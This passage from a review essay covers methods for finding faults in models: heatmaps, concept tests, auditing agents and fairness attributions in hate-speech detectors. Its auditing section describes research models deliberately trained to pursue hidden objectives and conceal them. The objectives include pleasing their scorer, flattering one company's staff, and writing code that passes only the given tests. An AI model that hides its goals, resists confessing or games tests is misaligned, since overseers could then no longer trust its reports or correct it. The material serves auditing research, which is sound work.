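| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well, and none highlighted the blur, even on images that contained it. Guided backpropagation did best on the tag, but its heatmaps looked much the same whichever model it was applied to. That fits earlier findings that heatmaps of this type barely depend on the network's upper layers.

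The false alarms are worse than they appear in the table. On the dog photos, the researchers also compared a normal model's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap, which would highlight only the tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for a model that did use the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which of the two models they had.

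The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by the paper's guide, so the two models' heatmaps of clean images differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods would not warn a user. The scores alone don't establish this, but it's plausible because a real user has only one model and can't compare its heatmaps with those of a normal one.

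The researchers also tested a concept method called TCAV. To find out whether the tag matters, a user collects images that contain it and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The classifier gives a direction that represents the tag, and TCAV measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for pre-puberty. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, missed the blur, and raised no false alarms. But the user has to think of testing for a tag. A radiologist had marked regions such as the finger joints and the wrist for use as clinical concepts, and their TCAV scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

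Choosing the concepts automatically did not help much. One method cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranks the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. If a user picks a tagged X-ray and notices that the top-ranked training images also have tags, the fault is obvious. But a user who relies on a standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, could be badly misled. That share was higher for the spurious models, so they looked better than the normal ones.

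### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups and told only one of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or no explanation at all. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings:

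| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and had been told about the spurious signal rejected the model that relied on it, and the researchers found evidence of this only for visible signals. This isn't very surprising, since TCAV can test for a signal, such as a tag, only after somebody has named it.

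The paper is slightly too negative about the uninformed group. With any of the three explanations, their median rating of the spurious model was 3, one point lower than the rating from people who saw no explanation, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. Those who saw training images also gave the normal model a 3, so those explanations may just have made people more cautious. But those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4, which suggests that they noticed something about the spurious model. Still, 3 is only the midpoint of the scale, and an engineer can feel vaguely uneasy about a model without finding the tag.

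### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain far more information than people can see in them. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model.

The researchers used a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image as planted signals. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each type. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is chance, and means the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations.

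The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it could possibly be, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations of spurious models, explanations of normal models)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

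They also found a serious problem with the older measures when they tested artificial heatmaps that were either perfect or pure noise. The perfect heatmaps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish an ideal explanation method from a useless one. The classifier's accuracy, by contrast, was 82% on the perfect heatmaps and 51% on the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported near-zero similarity between random images, so the index evidently depends a good deal on the kind of picture, and their cause-for-concern figures deserve less weight than the study with people.

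With real explanation methods, the classifier did better than chance in every case. On a set of flat shapes, it was 72% to 83% accurate with integrated gradients, 80% to 89% with influential training images, and 71% to 74% with a concept method. On a set of three-dimensional shapes, it was 99% to 100% accurate with integrated gradients. It was still at least 98% accurate on images that did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say those heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

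This more favourable result doesn't contradict the study with people. It shows that the explanations contain evidence of the fault, but the classifier had learned from labelled explanations of 70 models with exactly that fault. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could use the evidence to find an unknown fault. An engineer with one X-ray model has no such collection of examples, and if she knew enough to build one, she would already know what to look for. A fairer test would train the classifier on models with one kind of fault and try it on models with another.

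### Auditing a model with a concealed objective

Faults in language models are harder to spot in one respect, because a heatmap over words shows nothing as obvious as a tag in the corner of a photo. But an auditor can question a language model, though its answers may not be truthful.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, roughly to please the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Teams of auditors who did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The audit used several techniques, including a sparse autoencoder, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting the autoencoder's features.

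The audit shows that people can find a fault that nobody has described to them, and that an internal tool can help. But four teams using several techniques are too few to show how much the features added to what the teams could learn in other ways. The researchers also couldn't rerun the audit with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any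 was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tools were behavioural. A helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent the results, which raised success to between 52% and 58%. Five internal tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by about four percentage points on all models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

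Internal tools did help in individual cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the behavioural tools led to success in 15.

The researchers also found cases where a tool produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, the heatmaps of Cardozo and colleagues contained information that the viewer could not use.

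### When asking the model is enough

Behavioural tools may do well in such tests because the models' answers reveal so much. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to cite facts that the rule did not use.

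An AI auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. The researchers then measured how well its rule predicted the model's other decisions:

| Information for the auditor | No explanations | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
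| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any internal tool when its explanation was truthful. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best tool was relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, which improved accuracy by four or five points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and two other methods did not reliably help.

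The paper proves a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy an auditor could achieve with the information in brackets. D is the set of example decisions, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y on a new input X to someone who already has D and V. If I is zero, even a perfectly faithful tool adds nothing. This makes precise the first premise of the argument for interpretability, that behavioural tests leave an important question open.

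Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in a fact's score depended on whether the rule used that fact. For the tools not based on plain gradients or relevance patching, it was at most 2.3%. Some of these tools' scores depended in large part on which fact was being scored. An auditor could use them to see that the model was processing a car's colour, but not whether the rule used it.

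### Planted faults and natural ones

All these tests use planted faults, because otherwise nobody could mark the answers, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tried to make the models with a given quirk show it about equally often, but the internal tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. The tools often did worse when the quirk came from data mixed into an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. They did worse still on most models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model.

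That suggests the usual tests make the tools look better than they are, but there is some evidence that crude training can also make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that planting a quirk often damaged a model's general abilities. The logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they point towards, worked better on the less damaged models. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

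Wang and colleagues built models with faults much closer to the fairness concerns behind this research. The models learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for the young, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. Again, an AI auditor's success in finding these biases depended on how well the training had preserved the model's other qualities.

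In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected strange behaviour that arose naturally, rather than planting it, and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, the input names "max" and "min" apparently misled Gemma, an open-weight Google model, about the range of a short random-number function. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

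The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool describes activations in sentences, and an AI judge found that these explicitly stated cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

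Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they put something unusual into the activations. An auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, and the researchers report that similar strategies work on the models from the 2025 audit. Natural faults often depend on something already in the prompt, so the active concepts don't look unusual.

This experiment gave the predictor a specific cause to assess, so it doesn't directly test whether tools can suggest causes that nobody has thought of, which many researchers think is their most important use. The team therefore looked at four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it worked. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, but they were among the only public examples.

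### What makes an unknown fault findable

An auditor can find flaws like the pneumonia project's without looking inside the model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on 25 facts about stroke patients and planted a flaw in 24 of the models. In eight, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, would count as a good sign, much as asthma did in the pneumonia data. The others underestimated the risk for a particular group or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could send a model made-up patients and read its predictions, but could not see its weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts.

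The prompt told the language model which three kinds of problem to report, but not that anyone had planted them. An ordinary script written to look for those kinds found all 24 planted flaws. The language model also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to meet the threshold, and only 15% of the 1,089 were absent from the models being tested. The language model listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful attempts, which would help a user in a hurry. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on models with no planted flaw, so being listed first is weak evidence of a planted flaw.

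A fault's size and visibility clearly affect whether it is found. The only flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the eight reversals. In the X-ray study, people could notice a tag or a stripe if an explanation pointed to it, but none of the four heatmap methods revealed the blur, and neither did the concept method. The stroke models were also easier to search because they had only 25 named inputs and an auditor could vary each one, whereas there is no comparable list of everything that might be wrong with an X-ray.

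Access to the right data matters at least as much. Someone who looks at heatmaps of X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use tags won't see the tag highlighted, however good the method is. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the behavioural tools often worked because they got the model to reproduce something like its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool exposed this. A behavioural tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

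Internal tools are more useful when the auditor has little time or can test the model only a few times. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when the auditor saw three decisions and the model gave no truthful explanation. The improvement was about half as large with ten decisions and shrank further with more, so the tool was partly a substitute for more testing.

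Expertise is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared experts with beginners on the same unknown fault. An auditor who doesn't know that drowsiness is a bad sign after a stroke won't notice if a model has its effect reversed, and Liu and Yang had to give their script a list of established risk factors. A more skilled user may not be enough to make internal tools useful. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose agent was a fairly weak model, expect more capable agents to get more out of the tools. But the tools provided no benefit to Karvonen and colleagues, who used much stronger models from three companies and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

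## Explanation methods tested for bias in hate speech detection

In the blind tests, auditors had to find a fault without knowing what it was. But someone who checks a model for discrimination usually already has particular groups in mind, such as Muslims or women, and wants to know whether the model treats them differently and, if so, how to stop it. Many researchers think explanations can help answer both questions.

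### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Three are about observing unfairness:

- Explanations let people report whether a model meets a formal definition of fairness.
- Explanations let people trace where a model's unfairness comes from.
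- Explanations help people judge for themselves whether a model is fair.

Three are about changing something:

- Explanations let people reduce a model's formal unfairness.
- Explanations let people adjust a model to their own idea of fairness.
- Explanations make people see a model as fairer.

The remaining claim is simply that explanations help achieve fairness, with no mention of which kind or how.

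One of Deck and colleagues' three complaints about this literature is that many of its claims are vague and simplistic. For example, some articles call explanations a precondition for fairness, even though anyone who cares only about fair outcomes can compare a model's error rates across groups without explaining anything.

Many articles also give no moral argument for the kind of fairness they pursue. They treat any reliance on race or gender as unfair, although using this information sometimes helps the disadvantaged group. If only richer students can afford coaching and a second attempt at an entrance exam, the same score may mean different things for different groups, and a model given each student's group can account for this.

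Finally, some claims don't match what the tools can do. Popular attribution methods such as LIME show at most whether a model uses a protected attribute, which doesn't reliably show whether its outcomes are fair.

Making people see a model as fairer is an especially doubtful goal. The survey cites an experiment in which explanations made a model seem fairer to people even though the scenario presented it as unfair. Deck and colleagues would prefer explanations that make people see a model as fair only when it is.

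### From one explanation to a biased model

Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched the language processing literature and found that many papers gave fairness as a motivation, but only a handful used explanations to investigate bias. The studies they found all used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to just a few examples as a demonstration.

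Most attribution methods explain a single output. Suppose a hate speech detector flags a harmless comment about a mosque, and the explanation highlights "mosque". We learn something about that comment, but not how many other comments about mosques the detector gets wrong, or whether it makes the same mistake with churches. Someone also has to choose which comments to explain, so Balkır and colleagues argue that users must decide which bias to look for before the tool is useful.

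Users must also recognise the bias when they see it. Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and a detector may wrongly flag their posts. If the explanation highlights the slur, a user who doesn't know about this practice will probably think the detector had a good reason. The explanation would be faithful and plausible even though the detector was unfair.

Balkır and colleagues also note that fairness researchers mostly measure outcomes, while explanations are supposed to show whether the process was fair. Nobody has a good definition of a fair process, so in practice researchers check whether the model uses words tied to a protected attribute, such as "she" or "Muslim". At best this leads to "colourblind" models, which receive such words as input but don't use them.

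A model that ignores a protected attribute can still be unfair, because other features often carry the same information. A detector could ignore every mention of race and still wrongly flag more posts by Black writers if it had learned to associate African American English with toxicity. Fairness also does not require ignoring the attribute. As Deck and colleagues point out, hateful language differs depending on whom it targets, so a detector that takes the target into account can be both more accurate and fairer.

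### Measuring unfairness and reliance

Until recently, most of this debate relied on small demonstrations. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using five language models and two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label comments as toxic or not, and prompted three chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to make the same judgement. They left out models that reason step by step because those models' answers depended mostly on the intermediate steps rather than on the comment.

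The study covered race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). The researchers removed comments with slurs against these groups, since a slur can be legitimate evidence of toxicity.

They measured group fairness by how far each group's result lies from the average:

Disp = Σ |m_g − m̄|

Here m_g is the model's result for group g, such as the share of toxic comments it misses, and m̄ is the average over the groups. If a model misses 10% of toxic comments about Christians, 20% of those about Muslims and 30% of those about Jews, the average is 20% and the disparity is 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 percentage points. With only two groups, the disparity is the gap between them.

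For individual fairness, the researchers replaced the words that identify a group with words for another group and ran the model again:

IU(x) = | f(x) − (1 / (|G| − 1)) · Σ f(x with group g′) |

IU stands for individual unfairness, f is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the original comment, |G| is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group except the original one. Suppose a comment mentions Muslims and the model gives it a 0.80 probability of being toxic. The probability is 0.60 when the comment mentions Christians instead, and 0.50 when it mentions Jews. The two alternatives average 0.55, so the comment's individual unfairness is 0.25.

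The averaging can hide changes in the prediction when there are three groups. If the alternatives scored 0.95 and 0.65, their average would be 0.80 and the individual unfairness would be zero, even though each swap changed the probability by 0.15.

The last measure comes from the explanation. It is the attribution score of the group word with the largest effect in either direction:

reliance(x) = a_j*, where j* is the group word with the largest |a_j|

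If "Muslim" scores 0.10 and "mosque" scores −0.30, the reliance is −0.30.

Group and individual fairness can move in opposite directions. One standard way to reduce bias is to train on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped. For BERT and race, this lowered average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, making the model nearly colourblind in the sense of Balkır and colleagues. But the model became less fair by two group measures. The gap between the groups in missed toxic comments grew from 10 points to more than 18, and the gap in false alarms grew from 0.5 to 5.9.

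### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues first asked whether reliance could identify the predictions with high individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values to get a detection score. The table gives this score for race in Civil Comments, for nine of the 16 attribution method variants they tested. It also gives comprehensiveness, a common measure of faithfulness that records how much the model's confidence falls when researchers mask the words the explanation ranks highest.

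| Method | BERT: detection | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3 4B: detection | Qwen3 4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
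| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not tested | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Occlusion masks one word at a time and records how the output changes. Gradient methods are harder to turn into one score per word, because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers and the gradient has an entry for each number. The "mean" versions average these entries, so positive and negative ones cancel. The "length" versions take the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a word's entries are 3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the length is about 4.2. Wang and colleagues think the mean versions do badly because they must correctly identify whether each word raises or lowers the output.

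The best methods' reliance scores clearly track individual unfairness, though much less closely on Qwen3 than on BERT. A correlation of 0.32 means that reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness, but the scores can still be useful for sorting comments. When the researchers flagged the half of Qwen3 4B's predictions on race with the highest gradient-length scores, average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the total.

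Asking a language model to find the bias worked less well. When the researchers asked Qwen3 4B whether stereotypes had influenced its previous answers, it flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those 86 were fairer on average than the others. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, flagging 399 predictions with an average individual unfairness of 4.42, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which people looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when the explanations were occlusion scores that ignored the sign, but only 0.12 with the explanations that people found easiest to interpret. The study had no condition without explanations, so it did not measure how much the explanations helped.

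The argument for interpretability has two premises, that behavioural tests leave an important question open and that a tool shows what the output depends on. These results support the second premise better than the first. The researchers judged the explanations against individual unfairness, which is itself measured by a behavioural test. Anyone who has lists of words for each group can usually measure this unfairness directly by swapping the words and running the model once more for each alternative. Explanations aren't necessarily faster either, since occlusion on Qwen3 4B took about four seconds per comment.

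Explanations could still be useful when it is hard to list every relevant word or find a good substitute for it. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by calculating reliance only from pronouns such as "he" and "her", while measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. Bias detection was hardly worse, although someone still had to decide to look for gender bias.

### Choosing the fairer model

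A company choosing between models would like to know which is fairest. Wang and colleagues tested whether each model's average reliance on group words, calculated on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, predicted how the models ranked by individual unfairness on a separate test set. They compared seven versions of each older model and four of each chat model, most of them trained or prompted to reduce bias.

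Some attribution methods ranked the models well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments worked better and usually took less computation. For the four chat models, it reproduced the test ranking perfectly, although ranking so few models is not very hard. The researchers recommend against using explanations for this purpose.

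They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so a score of 0.2 in one model may not mean the same as 0.2 in another. Scores within one model remain comparable, which would explain why detection worked and selection did not. For group fairness, neither the explanation scores nor the direct measurements on validation comments did better than chance at ranking the models by their disparities on the test set.

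### Reducing bias during training

Explanations did better as part of training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

L = L_task + α · L_debias

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, L_debias is the average reliance on the group words in a comment, and α sets the weight of L_debias. Ross and colleagues had used much the same idea to make a network ignore grey squares. Editing a trained model's activations is an alternative that requires no such penalty.

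The results depend heavily on the choice of α. An earlier team tuned it for accuracy alone and got disappointing results. Wang and colleagues instead chose the value that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation comments, separately for each fairness measure.

The penalty consistently reduced the gap in missed toxic comments for all three kinds of bias. For example, using integrated gradients on BERT cut the racial gap from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1 and lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%. Penalties based on attention or on the gradient multiplied by the input gave the best overall balance.

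Not every measure improved. A second version of the integrated-gradients penalty raised the racial gap in false alarms from 1.0 to 3.7 points, even though the researchers had chosen α with that gap in mind. A team using this method therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. If a platform removes comments automatically, false alarms silence people who did nothing wrong, and missed hate speech leaves its targets exposed.

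Combining the penalty with older methods reduced individual unfairness further. For race, BERT's average individual unfairness was 4.50 after balancing the number of training comments about each group, 1.47 with one version of the penalty, and 0.01 with both. However, the researchers reported only individual unfairness for the combinations, and the earlier example of swapped training comments shows that it can be low even when gaps between groups are large.

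Balkır and colleagues warn that people can build models whose explanations hide their use of a protected attribute, so a reassuring explanation doesn't prove that a model is fair. Penalizing reliance on the attribute during training might accidentally have a similar effect, if it lowered the explanation scores but left the bias in place. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their detection test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most of the length-based methods still worked, but attention became much less informative, particularly when the penalty was based on attention. An auditor should check such a model with a different explanation method from the one used to train it.

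### Detection without faithfulness

The usual argument for using explanations to find bias rests on the assumption that they work because they are faithful. If so, the most faithful methods should detect bias best.

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it detects bias. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers of the network, had the best score on BERT for comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, but attention detected bias better with less than a third of that score. Occlusion is an even clearer example, because dropping the plus and minus signs from its scores reduced comprehensiveness on BERT from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved detection.

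This doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant. Across the 15 methods tested on each model, the published figures give a correlation between comprehensiveness and detection of about 0.2 for BERT and 0.5 for Qwen3 4B. With so few methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but the one for Qwen3 4B could reflect a real connection.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a method might score differently on faithfulness and bias detection. First, faithfulness tests judge the explanation of the whole comment, while bias detection uses only the scores of the group words, so an explanation could be wrong about most of a comment but right about "Muslim". Second, faithfulness tests mask words, while measures of individual unfairness compare one group word with another. A model might need a group word to interpret the sentence, even if its prediction doesn't depend on which group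 the word names.

The success of the length-based methods is also partly to be expected. Gradients measure the effect of changing a word slightly, and individual unfairness measures the effect of replacing it. These quantities are similar, so gradients can predict individual unfairness without revealing much about how the model reached its decision.

This makes explanations seem more like warnings of bias than accounts of the model's reasons. Such warnings are useful if they appear when the model is biased and not otherwise, but we have to test that directly. Doing well on a general test of faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method will find bias, and a method that finds bias may still describe the rest of the decision badly. The researchers therefore advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness score alone.

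### Do fairer models have better explanations?

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether improving a model's fairness also improves its explainability, and vice versa. They trained versions of RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to identify which of five medical jobs a person has from a short biography, and they compared results for men and women. In the data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. The second was to predict which human right a state had violated, based on the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights, and they compared results for Eastern European and other states.

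They used five methods meant to make models fairer and three meant to produce better explanations. In those three, one part of the model selects words or paragraphs, and another part predicts the answer from that selection alone. The table shows some of the results. The gap is the difference between the two groups in F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Overlap is the percentage of the evidence marked in the data that the model's explanation also included.

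| Training method | Jobs: gap | Jobs: faithfulness | Jobs: overlap | Court: gap | Court: faithfulness | Court: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.0 | 88.5 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on overconfidence | 1.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 | 2.9 | 78.8 | 49.9 |
| Gender-neutral wording | 4.2 | 88.0 | 48.7 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Basic selection model | 1.7 | 78.1 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 73.2 | 57.1 |

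The penalty on overconfidence halved the gap in the jobs task without improving the explanations. In the court task, the basic selection model matched the marked evidence much more closely, but its gap was slightly larger. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent.

The way faithfulness was measured weakens this conclusion. To compare all the models on equal terms, the researchers gave the selected words to a separate, larger RoBERTa model and checked how well it predicted the answer from them. This tests whether the words are informative, but not whether the original model used them. The selection models are faithful by design because their predictions depend only on the words they select, yet they scored lower than ordinarily trained models. The study is better evidence that fairness is unrelated to how useful or convincing an explanation looks.

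Brandl and colleagues' finding also doesn't contradict the detection results of Wang and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues used explanations to find unfair predictions within one model, while Brandl and colleagues compared the quality of explanations between models. Brandl and colleagues' own attributions did expose bias when it was extreme. They made a version of the jobs data in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. The ordinary model then had an F1 of 0 for male nurses, and the attributions ranked words such as "she" and "mrs." among the strongest evidence for its "nurse" predictions.

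On that extreme data, replacing names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones raised the score for male nurses to 61.5. On the original data, the same change widened the gap between men and women from about 2 points to 4. It also reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a person's gender from the model's activations from 93% to 65%. This is another case in which a model with less information about a protected attribute produced less equal results.

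### When the explanations are unfair

Explanations can be used to check whether a model is fair, but they can also treat groups unequally. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this problem deserves study in its own right. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and both get the loan. The explanation for one puts more weight on her debts, while the explanation for the other gives more credit for his income. Any fairness measure based only on the decisions would miss this difference.

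Their definition requires explanations to have the same distribution in both groups among people who are alike in every relevant way:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

E(X) is the explanation, X_rel is the set of facts relevant to the decision, and A is the protected attribute. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, which recalls Deck and colleagues' complaint about missing moral arguments. If income partly reflects past discrimination, the formula doesn't settle the moral question of whether to include it in X_rel.

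The loan example could also describe a fault in either the model or the explanation method. If the explanations are faithful, they correctly reveal that the model weighs debt differently for the two applicants, and the remedy would be to fix the model. If they are unfaithful, the model may treat both applicants alike, and the remedy would be to replace the explanation method.

Some evidence suggests that equal decisions don't guarantee equal explanations. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), a standard measure of outcome fairness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much explanations differed between groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) covered six explanation methods and three datasets, and found that gaps in explanation quality were more likely when the model was complex.

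Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended this to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, comparing explanations of sentences about men and women. Many of the sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". All six attribution methods could show significant gender differences in faithfulness, in stability under small changes to the input, and in complexity. The differences remained when they trained models only on unbiased data, which suggests that the explanation methods were largely responsible.

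Evidence about explanations that language models write themselves is less convincing so far. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, and asked them to justify it. Changing only the person's demographic description, often through the name, changed the length of the justification by a mean of 30 words and a median of 13.5. All eight measures of difference were highly significant, but this shows little, because the test checked only whether the size of the difference was above zero. Almost any change in wording would meet that standard, including one caused by swapping two names from the same group. A better test would compare swaps between groups with swaps within a group.

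If an explanation method is less accurate for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians, an auditor using it to look for bias in a hate speech detector will miss more of the bias against Muslims. Wang and colleagues average their detection scores over groups, which could hide such a difference. However, they report that the best methods' correlations were mostly significant in every combination of group and label, or in all but one.

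## Editing gender and race out of a model's activations

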